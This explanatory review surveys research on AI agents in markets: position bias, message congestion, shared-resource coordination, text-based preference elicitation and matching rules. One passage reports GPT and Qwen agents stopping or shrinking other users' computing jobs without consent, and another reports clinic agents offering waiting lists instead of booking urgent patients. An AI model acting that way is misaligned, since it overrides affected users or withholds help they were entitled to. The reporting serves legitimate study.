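Sellers can also use agents to write product descriptions. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues had a seller's agent make small changes to descriptions to suit particular searches, and some products gained a lot of market share. The shopping agents in their simulated store avoided products marked as sponsored and favoured those the platform endorsed, which gives the platform another way to steer purchases without changing prices.

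### Showing the offers together

To reduce the race to reply, the platform could collect proposals for a fixed time and then show them to the assistant together, in random order. A restaurant that replies after five seconds would then be as likely to be seen first as one that replies after two, provided both meet the deadline. The platform should shuffle the order separately for each customer. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) did this in an experiment where agents chose songs, so that any preference for early positions would favor different songs for different agents.

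Shuffling makes the market fairer to businesses, but it helps customers only if their agents compare what they see. Suppose an agent takes whatever is at the top with probability b and otherwise finds the best of n offers. In random order, the best offer wins with probability

(1 − b) + b/n.

With three offers, that is 93 percent if b is 0.1 but only 40 percent if b is 0.9. If b is 1, the platform makes the winner depend on chance instead of speed.

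Bansal and colleagues did not test this remedy, and no published follow-up appears to have done so. No one seems to have repeated the first-proposal test with newer models either. In a March 2026 talk on *Magentic Marketplace* at Microsoft Research's online forum, Bansal repeated that "speed beats quality" and left open how to design markets in which both sides use AI. There is more evidence on how models choose when they see all the options at once, as they would under this remedy.

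Much of the evidence is encouraging. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels and repeated each choice with the order reversed. For 23 of the models, choices depended on more than position. These included GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which both responded clearly to price and quality. The other five, all small open models, took the first hotel 88 to 100 percent of the time. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models on average recommended the fifth hotel in a list only 3.7 percentage points less often than the first, although Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points.

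Position still matters a great deal when agents have little else to go on. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) had models choose between software tools. With two neutral listings, the OpenAI models and DeepSeek picked the first 80 to 97 percent of the time, while Claude picked it 21 percent of the time. If the two offers are equally good, this bias does not harm the customer, but it does serious harm to a business that always appears in the position the model disfavors. No fixed order would be neutral, because the models favor different positions, and that is a good reason to shuffle the listings.

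Besbes and colleagues tested three newer models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and still found position effects, which differed from model to model. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026) found that shuffling search results made almost no difference to how well Gemini Decision 1 ranked documents and did not hurt GPT-6 Luna. But ranking documents is a different task from making a purchase, and none of these tests let the model pay before it had seen all the options. A model that is excellent at comparing offers shown together could still accept the first one it receives when they arrive separately.

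For that reason, collecting the offers before showing them to the agent probably matters more than shuffling them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored position in Microsoft's search results but almost always took the first proposal. This suggests that it stopped too early rather than that it couldn't compare offers. An experiment could test which explanation is right by holding back all three proposals until the last one was ready.

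A short deadline would still favour businesses that respond quickly. A longer one would keep customers waiting and may bring in more offers than the agent can handle, given what happened with long search results, though complete proposals with prices should be easier to compare than names and descriptions. If the platform shortens the list first, its ranking again decides which businesses the agent considers. A restaurant could also register under two names to get two places in the shuffle, so the platform would have to check who is behind each offer. Waiting for the deadline also wouldn't stop fake awards or hidden instructions from reaching the agent along with the honest offers.

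Users could try a version of the remedy without the platform's help by telling their agents not to pay until they have three suitable offers or ten minutes have passed. The general instruction to find the lowest price was evidently not enough in Microsoft's market. Researchers could easily test whether a specific instruction to wait would work, since the code and the invented customers are public.

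## What happens when every user has an agent: crowded inboxes and shared resources

To collect ten offers, an agent has to ask at least ten businesses. Asking takes its user almost no effort, but somebody at each business has to read the request and decide whether to answer. Economists call this kind of burden an externality, meaning an effect of a decision on people who had no part in making it. Users have no reason to consider that burden when they tell their agents how widely to ask, so agents that each serve their own user well can together send far more requests than businesses can handle.

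### Twenty tenants and ten landlords

Suppose twenty people are looking for flats, and each of ten landlords has an hour a day for enquiries. Reading a message takes one minute and answering it takes another five. If every tenant writes to five landlords, each landlord gets ten messages and has just enough time to answer them all, so every tenant gets five replies.

Now the nurse has her agent write to all ten landlords. She gets more than nine replies, while the average for everyone else falls only from 5 to about 4.7. The other tenants have the same reason to write more. Once all twenty write to all ten landlords, each landlord spends twenty minutes reading and has time for only eight answers. Tenants send twice as many messages as before and get four replies each instead of five. No tenant can do better by cutting back alone, because one who returned to five messages would get only two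 replies.

A landlord with r messages, where r is between 10 and 60, can answer this share of them:

(60 − r) / 5r.

The share is 100 percent at ten messages, 40 percent at twenty and 4 percent at fifty.

### A simulated market for contractors

Krishnan and Imas (2026), in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, simulated a larger market of this kind, in which customers look for contractors. Each customer has a true set of six weights, adding up to 1, that describe how much they care about six attributes of a contractor. If x₁ to x₆ are a contractor's scores on those attributes, the quality of a match is

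w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ − search costs.

A match forms only if it is worth enough to both sides.

The platform has to infer the weights. A standard form covers a few coarse priorities, such as price, availability and distance, which is enough for someone who wants a television mounted but not for someone who needs a historic staircase repaired. With free text, customers describe what they want, and a language model or a simpler rule-based program turns the description into weights.

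Krishnan and Imas combined these kinds of intake with two ways of matching. Under search, customers message contractors one at a time until they are matched. Under central matching, the platform draws up a shortlist and chooses a match that both sides accept.

Free text improved the matches, mostly because the language model could extract more information from messy writing than the rule-based program could. Follow-up questions added little, though Krishnan and Imas think better prompts might make them more useful.

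Which way of matching did better depended on how much attention each message cost. Say search produces quality qₛ after kₛ messages, central matching produces q꜀ after k꜀, and each message costs c. Central matching is better when

c > (qₛ − q꜀) / (kₛ − k꜀).

Suppose search reaches a match quality of 0.80 after six messages and central matching reaches 0.70 after one. Central matching is then better if c, the amount each message subtracts from match quality, is above 0.02. If free text raises central matching's quality to 0.78, that threshold falls to 0.004. An agent makes its own user's share of c tiny, which favours search, but it does not reduce the contractor's share.

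When every customer in the simulation had an agent, requests rose fivefold, the response rate fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent. For every 100 requests contractors had received before, of which they answered 48, they now received 500 and answered about ten. If they had still answered 48, the response rate would have fallen only to about 10 percent. The model must therefore include something like a limit on reading time, so that more requests reduce the number of answers as well as the share.

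### What the prices did

Krishnan and Imas then added money and an exchange, where agents could show how much they wanted a match by how much they would pay. This restored most of the lost welfare. With 100 customers and 100 contractors, there are 10,000 possible conversations, but an exchange can work with a few messages from each of the 200 participants.

The remedy therefore goes beyond charging for messages and replaces most of the conversations, so the drop in congestion is largely built into the design. Krishnan and Imas had tested the idea earlier, in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, with agents that each held one good and wanted another. With barter, the success rate fell below 50 percent once there were 8 to 12 agents, and a central planner without money did only slightly better. An exchange with money reached 100 percent. But the researchers assumed that the exchange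 worked perfectly, and prices never moved in their eight-agent run, so those prices cannot have shown which goods had become scarce.

Prices also work best when sellers do not care who buys, as Krishnan and Imas point out with the example of oranges. A restorer of old staircases, however, may care a good deal about who the client is.

The direction of the main result follows from assuming that agents send more requests and that contractors' capacity to answer does not grow with them. The 88 percent figure depends on the particular numbers used and is not a forecast. Real contractors could use their own agents to screen requests. The result for free text also relies on each customer having six stable weights for a model to recover, although adding some noise to the preferences made little difference.

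### Four groups with something to share

Agents can also get in each other's way without sending any messages. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services without seeing one another's choices. The published figures imply that service A could handle six requests and service B two, so the group could complete eight. When the agents all acted on the same evidence that A was working again, all nine sometimes chose A and left B idle. If they had known the capacities and each chosen A with probability 0.81, they would have completed 7.29 requests on average. Each agent's choice was sensible, but they had identical prompts and nothing to make them choose differently.

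*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether agents do better when they can talk. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The models were Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and terra, and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model was tested in every setting. The table shows the results for the two Claude models, with Opus 5 first, when team members could message one another.

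| Shared resource | Score | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of changes merged in time, as a share of the best plan | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
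| Group meal or trip | Orders and bookings that honour one user's special request | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

In one computing scenario, four researchers share a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that models process, but their work needs 288 million. Nadia needs her results for a decision on Monday, while Rosa says Friday would be fine. All the jobs start automatically, so unless somebody cancels some of them, the budget can run out with most of the work half done.

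Often no agent acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Teams that could not communicate did even worse, achieving 7 percent of the possible value with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5.

Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, and results improved at every team size. A lead told to rank jobs by value even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. That comparison is not quite fair, because the coordinator was told only to "Do your best for everyone", not to rank jobs. This wording also complicates the main result, because the coordinator started with a goal that covered the whole group and with all the requests, while each team agent started with neither. The experiment shows the combined effect of these differences, which is still relevant to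 a group of users because they would face the same differences when choosing between the two arrangements.

The software teams had a similar problem with priorities. Four users each wanted a fix merged before a deadline, but there was not enough capacity to test all four. The coordinator's merges followed the order of value in at least 97 percent of pairs, compared with at most 49 percent for the teams' merges. Once the agents knew the release manager's priorities, Opus 5 teams did about as well without a lead as with one.

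### Messages that arrive too late

The group meals failed for a different reason. One user might want only a side dish, and that user's agent would tell the others. The agent that placed the order had received the request in 94 to 99 percent of completed team orders, but the request was in its working text at the time of ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. The agents in Microsoft's marketplace made a similar mistake when they paid before the other offers had arrived.

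Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with the platform blocking checkout until the ordering agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1 percent of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5 percent of reruns without the block. Letting only one designated agent check out made almost no difference. In fresh runs, house rules against ordering early or changing other people's items helped teams succeed more often, but still less often than the coordinator.

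The clinic results suggest that letting agents communicate does not necessarily improve outcomes. The calendar was full, so an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved somebody else's. Sonnet 5 agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice instead, and Opus 5 agents tended to book a later day. Opus 5 teams succeeded 81.0 percent of the time when agents could not message one another and 69.5 percent when they could, though even without messaging they could share information through patient notes. Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives raised Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's rate under its original instructions. Much of the gap in the clinic therefore came from poor procedures, which an operator can fix while letting everyone keep their agent.

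### What a single agent puts at risk

A shared agent sees everyone's requests, including details that users might not want to share with each other. It also cannot argue for one user against another, so its operator has to decide whose needs come first. Paliskara and colleagues told one version of the team lead that giving somebody nothing was "a normal, defensible outcome". That may be right for a computing budget, but the person who gets nothing no longer has an agent of their own to object.

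Giving each user a separate agent does not guarantee protection either. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario. Scoring runs by total value therefore rewards behaviour that the affected users would probably consider a breach.

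The coordinator's advantage also depends on honest users. Rosa said her work could wait, which gave any agent that ranks by urgency a good reason to drop it. If she expected that, she would do better to invent a Monday deadline. If everyone else did the same, the coordinator would have four urgent requests and no way to rank them. Paliskara and colleagues scripted the users' messages, so the experiment did not test whether users would misreport. Users might give up less by delegating instead to a mediator, which acts by a rule announced in advance and only for those who choose it.

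### Evidence from job applications

Employers already receive large numbers of applications that took little effort to write. These take up employers' time and can make each application less informative. A carefully tailored letter used to be a sign that the applicant was able and interested, partly because it took effort to write.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The tool tailored letters more closely to the job, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52 percent, and employers turned to work histories instead. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) used data from Freelancer.com to estimate what would happen if written applications stopped revealing ability altogether. In the estimated model, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19 percent less often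 and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often.

These findings limit what recipients can gain by having agents read their messages, because even an agent that reads every letter cannot recover differences the letters no longer contain. Relying on work history also disadvantages able people who have little of it. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, show in theory that the best hiring rule moves towards using the record alone as applicants with similar records differ more in how well they can polish their applications. They propose admitting people with strong records directly and giving some of the others a second route based on what they submit.

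*Reducing congestion in labor markets*, by Horton, Vasserman and Watt, reports a field experiment that put a soft cap on the number of applicants for some openings in an online labour market. Employers could lift the cap by clicking a button. In their slides on the experiment, *Job-Seekers Send Too Many Applications*, Horton and Vasserman say that for many employers, further applications weren't worth the trouble of that click.

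Fradkin, Bhole and Horton (2026), in *Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search*, found that just showing jobseekers how many people had already applied steered them towards less crowded vacancies, although it also increased the total number of applications. Agents running on the same model might instead all apply to the same vacancy with no applicants.

### Fees and who pays them

A fee that makes senders take account of the burden they put on others is what economists call a Pigouvian charge. Shahidi and colleagues see an example in "pay-per-crawl", a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets websites charge AI agents for access. They also expect some social media platforms to charge for posts. A fee can also restore some of the lost information, since a sender who pays to write probably has a reason.

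The charge should apply to the action that causes the harm. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a fee each time a user delegates browsing to an agent, because agents dilute the human attention that websites sell to advertisers. A fee per delegation would do little for the landlords, since an agent could pay once and still write to all ten.

Even a well-chosen fee can leave users worse off. Suppose a fifth reply is worth $3 to each of the twenty tenants, a sixth is worth $2, and later ones are worth less. A fee of $2.50 per message would make each tenant stop at five messages, and landlords could answer everything again. But each tenant would pay $12.50 to regain one reply worth about $3. Total welfare rises if the $250 in fees counts as a gain to whoever collects it, but the tenants were better off with crowded inboxes and no fee.

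The platform could solve this by dividing the money equally among the tenants. Each would get $12.50 back, and only those who sent more messages than average would pay more than they got back. Giving the money to the landlords instead would compensate them for the time the messages take, but it would also reward landlords for advertising flats they did not mean to let.

The same $2.50 is a bigger sacrifice for a tenant with little money, so willingness to pay a fee partly reflects wealth rather than need. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) warns that unequal access to agents could create disparities in power and opportunity. Message fees could widen these disparities, because users whose weaker agents pick unsuitable landlords would have to pay for more attempts. A gentler option would be to charge only for prominence and leave ordinary applications free. *Sponsored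 Advertising in Labor Markets* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) considers a market-based way of this kind for keen jobseekers to signal their interest and stand out.

### Caps and central matching

A cap of five messages per tenant would restore the landlords' reply rate to 100 percent without charging anybody. It treats rich and poor alike, but it gives someone with simple needs the same allowance as someone who needs a wheelchair-accessible flat near a particular hospital. The platform also has to choose the right number and stop people from opening second accounts. Greenhouse, a recruiting-software company, lets candidates mark one application a month as a job they especially want, rather than limiting how many applications they send.

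A platform needs to know less to cap the number of applications each recipient gets, as Horton and colleagues did, because the recipient can lift the cap. But with agents, the first twenty places might fill within seconds, and only the fastest applicants would be considered again. The platform could avoid that by collecting applications for a day, then either drawing twenty at random or letting the recipient's agent choose among them, if the applications still contain enough information.

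Central matching removes the need for most messages and, unlike a fee or a cap, can compare everybody at once. But users must trust the platform with their preferences and accept its rule for weighing them against other people's. Central matching also depends on the platform getting those preferences right. In Krishnan and Imas's simulation, a paragraph of free text has to convey only six numbers. Researchers have begun to test how well such paragraphs work for human subjects with real preferences.

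## Turning written descriptions into preferences that a matching rule can use

A platform can assign fifty jobs to fifty people in one calculation, but it first needs each person's ranking of all fifty jobs, or the value they place on each one. A full ranking involves 1,225 pairwise comparisons.

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025) tested whether a language model could work out those preferences from a short description in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, the working paper behind the forecast by Shahidi and colleagues.

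The 781 participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each ranked 50 typical Prolific tasks, which appeared in random order. Fully sorting a random list of that length takes at least about 39 moves on average, but participants' final lists were only about 19 moves from the starting order. Most people had moved their favourites to the top, perhaps moved a few tasks to the bottom, and left the middle almost untouched.

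The problem persisted when the stakes were higher. In a companion study, teams of business students ranked 31 companies, knowing that the ranking would decide whom they worked with all semester. They had days to decide but still left their lists partly unsorted, though less so.

### From a paragraph to numbers

Before ranking any tasks, the Prolific participants wrote a paragraph of advice to a friend who would pick tasks for them, including what to avoid. They could earn a bonus if the advice matched the ranking they gave afterwards. One participant ruled out tasks that needed a webcam. Another wanted no tasks about animals, because upsetting material had appeared without warning in an earlier study. Unlike a ranking, rules like these also cover tasks the person has never seen.

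Rusak and colleagues then had a language model turn each description into numbers, using a method from the economics of risk. The participant's favourite task gets a value of 1 and the least suitable task gets 0. For any other task, the model estimates the probability p at which the participant would be equally happy with that task for certain or with a gamble that gives the favourite with probability p and the worst task otherwise. The value of the task is then

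p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

A shopping survey is rated 0.7 if it seems as good as a 70 percent chance of getting the favourite task. The model rated tasks in batches of six because it sometimes returned the wrong number of values for longer lists.

The numbers came from both the written description and the participant's own ranking. The model picked the worst task from the description, but the favourite was the task the participant had ranked first, so a platform using this method would still have to ask people for their favourite.

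The model's rankings agreed with participants' own rankings much more than random orderings did. Agreement was also higher for people who made more moves while sorting (the correlation between moves and disagreements was −0.38). The researchers take this as a sign that the model understood people better than the raw comparison suggests, since it couldn't be expected to match items that someone had left in random order. They are probably right, although people who sort carefully may also write clearer descriptions, which could explain some of the correlation.

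### Choosing in random order

The simplest rule in the experiment was random serial dictatorship. The platform puts the participants in random order, and each in turn gets the remaining item they ranked highest. The rule is strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can get a better item by submitting a false ranking. A person's ranking doesn't affect their place in the order or what earlier participants take, and a truthful ranking gets them the item they like most among those left.

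Random serial dictatorship uses only the order of the items on each list, so it treats a slight preference the same as a strong one. *A Truthful Cardinal Mechanism for One-Sided Matching* (2019) shows how unfair this can be. If all n participants rank the same item first, each has a 1/n chance of getting it, even if one of them values only that item and the others would be nearly as happy with their second choice.

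### Buying chances with artificial money

The Hylland–Zeckhauser rule, published in 1979, takes account of how strongly people feel. Everyone gets the same budget of artificial money, which is worthless outside the market, and spends it on chances of getting each item. The platform looks for prices at which the chances people want to buy add up to 100% for each item. It then uses those chances to draw the assignment at random.

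Suppose Ada and Ben each have 100 tokens, and both prefer a flat by the park to a flat by the station. The platform sets the price of the park flat at 200 tokens and the price of the station flat at zero. Each buys a 50 percent chance of the park flat. A coin toss decides who gets it, and the other person takes the station flat. If Ben preferred the station flat, both could get their preferred flat for certain, as long as each flat was priced at 100 tokens or less.

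With two people and two flats, random serial dictatorship gives the same chances. When Ada and Ben both want the same flat, how strongly each wants it makes no difference, because any increase in Ada's chance of getting it lowers Ben's by the same amount.

That changes with a third tenant, Cara, and a third flat by the motorway. All three tenants rank the park flat first and the motorway flat last, but Ada values the park, station and motorway flats at 100, 90 and 0, while Ben and Cara value them at 100, 10 and 0. Random serial dictatorship gives everyone a one-in-three chance of each flat. Under Hylland–Zeckhauser, prices of 200, 100 and 0 tokens clear the market. Ada buys the station flat outright, and Ben and Cara toss a coin for the park flat. On average, all three do better than under random serial dictatorship.

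Unlike random serial dictatorship, this rule can be manipulated, as *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) notes. Suppose Ada claims the station flat is worth only 40 to her. She would no longer spend her whole budget on it at the old prices, so the platform has to set new prices of about 273 tokens for the park flat and 27 for the station flat. She can now buy a 30 percent chance of the park flat and a 70 percent chance of the station flat. (The new prices would also have cleared the market if everyone had reported honestly, so the example assumes the platform would have chosen the old ones in that case.) The table shows the average value each tenant gets.

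| Tenant | Random serial dictatorship | Hylland–Zeckhauser, all honest | Hylland–Zeckhauser, Ada misreports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 63 | 90 | 93 |
| Ben | 37 | 50 | 37 |
| Cara | 37 | 50 | 37 |

Ada gains 3, and the other two lose 13 each. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design*, explains that the incentive to misreport fades in large markets, where one person's report hardly moves the prices. But Aldridge also cites a 1990 theorem by Lin Zhou that no rule based on numerical values can be fully efficient and strategy-proof while treating identical participants identically. In large markets, even approximate prices also become extremely hard to compute.

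Using gambles to produce the numbers also requires people to weigh risks consistently, and many don't. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, extend the rule to much less orderly preferences, including circular ones, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. They prove that there is still an assignment in which nobody would rather have someone else's chances and no change would make everyone better off. The result doesn't help when the model has inferred someone's preferences incorrectly.

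### Which matches people chose

Rusak and colleagues placed each participant in two simulated markets of fifty people. They filled the crowded market with the 49 people whose rankings were most like the participant's own, and the uncrowded market with the 49 whose rankings differed most.

Random serial dictatorship used people's own rankings, and Hylland–Zeckhauser used the model's numbers. The researchers also simulated a job application game, using the single task each participant had applied for. If several people applied for the same task, one got it at random and the others got nothing. Only 23 percent of participants applied for the task they had ranked first, which suggests they took the competition seriously.

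Two days later, 704 participants returned to see the tasks that the three rules had given them in one of the two markets. Without knowing which rule had produced which task, they each chose their favorite. In uncrowded markets, about 45 percent chose the task from the application game and 35 percent the one from random serial dictatorship, which leaves roughly 20 percent for Hylland–Zeckhauser. In crowded markets, random serial dictatorship came first and the application game fell to around 30 percent. Hylland–Zeckhauser's share rose substantially but stayed below random serial dictatorship's, so it cannot have been much above 35 percent.

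In the experiment, matches generated by the language model became more attractive when many people wanted the same tasks. The paper's abstract overstates this result when it says that participants prefer these matches "over simpler alternatives under high congestion". Random serial dictatorship is a simpler alternative, and more people chose its matches than the model's.

This comparison can't show how much of that was due to the descriptions, because the researchers changed the rule and the source of the preferences at the same time. Running random serial dictatorship on the model's rankings would have separated the two effects. The comparison also favored the application game. In the simulations, that game often left people with nothing, but participants were choosing among tasks they had already won, so their choices didn't reflect that risk.

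The simulations are more favourable to Hylland–Zeckhauser. In crowded markets it produced higher total welfare by the model's numbers, but this measure is partly circular because the rule used the same numbers to assign the tasks. It also appeared to withstand crowding better when the researchers judged the matches by participants' own rankings. But the middle of those rankings was close to random, and people still picked the other rule's tasks more often when they could compare them directly.

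Descriptions should help most with ranking the middle of the list, but the follow-up study barely tested that. Even in crowded markets, 67 percent of participants had at least one of their top ten tasks available. When the researchers ran random serial dictatorship on randomly selected groups of fifty, about 90 percent of matches came from people's top fifteen. A platform using that rule may therefore need only a carefully sorted list of each person's favourites, unless tastes overlap heavily.

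### Longer lists

The 2025 experiment used only one list length. In a later version, summarised in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, the same three researchers varied the number of options between 10 and 100. As the list grew, the effort people put into ranking levelled off and their choices became less stable. Descriptions were less affected by longer lists, since a model can evaluate one more option with almost no extra computation. The summary gives no figures, so we can't tell how long a list has to be before a description works better than a person's own ranking.

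*Text as the Richest Preference Signal* (Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe, 2026) also suggests that text is a good source of information about preferences. It compared written profiles with collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the choices of similar users. The profiles did much better when there was little data on a person's past choices, and remained competitive as the data grew. Combining both with a table of features drawn from the text worked best.

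An agent can also ask questions instead of relying on one paragraph. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues, 2025) presents language-model proxies that use ordinary language to learn what bidders want in auctions for combinations of goods. The best design came close to an efficient outcome with about a fifth as many questions as a conventional method.

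### Two meetings or unlimited clones

Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, asks whether a huge choice of candidates can make up for an imperfect description of each one. In the model, each person is a point in a space with k dimensions, one for each trait. The searcher, called Subject, is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, and everyone else is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The closer someone is to Subject, the better the match.

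Subject can meet m people and choose the one with the closest traits, which Subject observes without error. Alternatively, a platform can make an AI clone of each person, copying each trait with a random error. The platform compares Subject's clone with n others and matches Subject with the real person whose clone is closest.

With a single trait, the closest of m people is on average 1/(m + 1) away. Searching more clones cannot bring the platform's best match arbitrarily close, because two clones can look identical when the people behind them differ. If the clones' errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, meeting 17 people is better than searching an unlimited number of clones. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always beats searching an unlimited number of clones, and that two meetings are enough when there are sufficiently many traits.

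To see why, consider how far away people are in a space with many dimensions. A random person is on average

k / (k + 1)

from Subject, and the closer of two random people is nearer by

k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1)).

Almost everyone is near the edge of the ball, so even the best candidates are only slightly closer than the rest. Errors also add up across traits, until the platform mostly picks people whose clones look right because of those errors. As the number of traits grows, the platform's advantage over a random choice shrinks faster than the advantage of meeting a second person.

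In a simulation with 10,000 candidates and an error variance of 0.05 per trait, the platform did better when there were few traits, but meeting two people did better from about 150 traits onwards. Neither method achieves much at that point: with 150 traits, a random person is 0.993 away on average, and the closer of two is 0.990 away. The theorem shows that meeting two people is better than using the platform, but not that two meetings are likely to produce a good match.

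The result depends on the assumption that the error per trait stays the same as traits are added. People differ less on each trait as the number of traits grows, because everyone stays inside a ball of the same size. With 10 traits, the combined error of two clones has a variance of 0.1 per trait, close to the variance of 0.083 among real people around Subject. With 150 traits, the error variance is 15 times the real variance.

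Suppose instead that each clone had a total error variance of 0.05, spread over all its traits. With many traits, the best match in an unlimited pool would be about √(2 × 0.05), or 0.32, away, and two meetings would not find a match that close. Searching a pool of realistic size would still help much less. Even with perfect clones, the closest of 10,000 people would be about 0.94 away if there were 150 traits.

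Liang's assumption is reasonable for someone who cares about many unrelated things, since a paragraph can mention only a few of them and the model has to guess the rest, but less so if a few traits predict the others. Liang acknowledges this, but cites research on couples suggesting that compatibility depends on more than a few traits. The Prolific tasks varied mainly in pay, length and type of work, so descriptions could work well there and still fail on a dating site.

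Liang conjectures that using the platform to draw up a shortlist and then meeting the people on it would add little when there are very many traits, because the shortlist would be almost a random sample. Better clones would help, because for any fixed number of traits, the best match in an unlimited pool approaches a perfect match as the clones' errors shrink.

If the platform has more data about some people, their clones are more accurate, and a person looking for a match is more likely to match with one of them, even though they are no more compatible on average. In a large pool, the probability of matching with one of them approaches 1 as the number of traits grows. Someone who writes two careful pages could therefore have an advantage over an equally suitable person who writes three lines.

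### Honesty when the report is a paragraph

Strategy-proofness applies only to the ranking that the model submits, so users may still gain by describing their preferences incompletely or inaccurately in the text it reads. For example, if someone writes that they like short tasks but care about pay, the model might put a five-minute task that pays a dollar at the top. They might get a more accurate ranking by leaving out their preference for short tasks.

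Dube's limit on what users can gain by misleading their own agents takes a simple form here. Let r be the user's true ranking, M(T) the ranking the model makes from an honest text T, and s everyone else's reports. If the rule F is strategy-proof, no other text T′ can do better than submitting r itself:

u(F(M(T′), s), r) ≤ u(F(r, s), r).

A user who slants their description can therefore gain at most what they lost from the misreading. But users rarely know how a model will interpret their text, so trying to correct a misreading could easily make it worse.

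Hylland–Zeckhauser offers no such protection. Even if the model understood her perfectly, Ada could gain by falsely writing that she could put up with the station flat if she had to. The conversion method limits exaggeration by setting everyone's favourite at 1 and their worst option at 0, so nobody can claim to want everything more than other people do. This doesn't prevent Ada's lie, which is about the flat she ranks between those two.

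Aldridge proposes asking people to score how much they value each feature, such as 8 out of 10 for a school's mathematics teaching and 5 for its arts. The method then matches people along the one dimension that best separates the schools. This is much faster to compute and comes close to the best result when a single dimension captures most of the differences. But the method's measure of truthfulness compares only the overall spread of a person's true and reported scores, so a parent who swapped the scores for mathematics and arts would be rated perfectly truthful.

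No published experiment seems to have tested whether people slant their descriptions to get a better match. Participants in the Prolific study had no reason to, because their bonus depended on describing their tastes accurately. Rusak and colleagues list strategic manipulation as a remaining challenge. The closest evidence is Dube's auction test, where clients gained by exaggerating to agents whose bids had a hidden cap. A direct test could assign people values for a set of tasks, pay them according to the task they receive, and let them rewrite their descriptions after seeing the resulting ranking. Researchers could then check against the assigned values whether each rewrite made the ranking more or less accurate.

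Platforms could also let users edit the ranking itself before it goes to the rule. Under random serial dictatorship, users would then have no reason to slant their written descriptions, and most would need to check only the top of the list. Under Hylland–Zeckhauser, editing the numbers would let users fix the model's mistakes, but would also make it easier for Ada to enter exactly 40 for the station flat.

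## Five matching rules tested on language-model agents

Even if every agent understands its user perfectly, the platform still needs a rule to turn the rankings into matches. Random serial dictatorship and Hylland–Zeckhauser assign things that have no preferences. But employers care whom they hire, and many schools give some pupils priority over others, so rules for those markets usually take rankings from both sides.

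### One job market under four rules

Ann, Bo and Cy are looking for work, and firms P, Q and R have one job each. Ann wants Q most, then P, then R. Bo and Cy both want P most, then Q, then R. P ranks Ann first, then Cy, then Bo. Q ranks Bo first, then Ann, then Cy. R will take anyone.

Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, applicants apply to firms in order of preference, and each firm tentatively holds the best applicant so far. Ann applies to Q, and Bo and Cy apply to P. P holds Cy and rejects Bo, who then applies to Q. Q prefers Bo to Ann, so it rejects Ann, who applies to P. P prefers Ann to Cy, so it rejects Cy, who applies to Q, which prefers Bo, and then to R. The final matching is Ann at P, Bo at Q and Cy at R.

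This matching is stable, because any firm that an applicant would rather work for has hired someone it ranks higher. But Ann and Bo would both prefer to swap jobs, so the matching is not Pareto efficient if only applicants count. It is Pareto efficient if firms count too, because a swap would leave both P and Q with someone they like less. The loss to applicants can be substantial. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2024) cites an estimate that about 4,300 pupils in New York City's 2006–07 high-school match could have had a school they preferred without making any other pupil worse off.

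Kesten had proposed a remedy in 2010, called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (the "adjusted rule" from here on). It runs deferred acceptance once and looks for anyone who held a place, caused someone else to be rejected from it, and then lost it. Cy did this at P, where he kept Bo out and then lost the job to Ann. The rule deletes P from Cy's list and runs deferred acceptance again. This time Ann keeps Q, Bo keeps P, and Cy gets R as before.

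Top trading cycles produces the same matching through a different procedure. Each applicant points to the firm they want most, and each firm points to the applicant it ranks highest. Ann points to Q, Q to Bo, Bo to P, and P back to Ann. Each applicant in such a loop gets a job at the firm they point to, so Ann and Bo in effect trade their claims on P and Q. The procedure then repeats with whoever is left.

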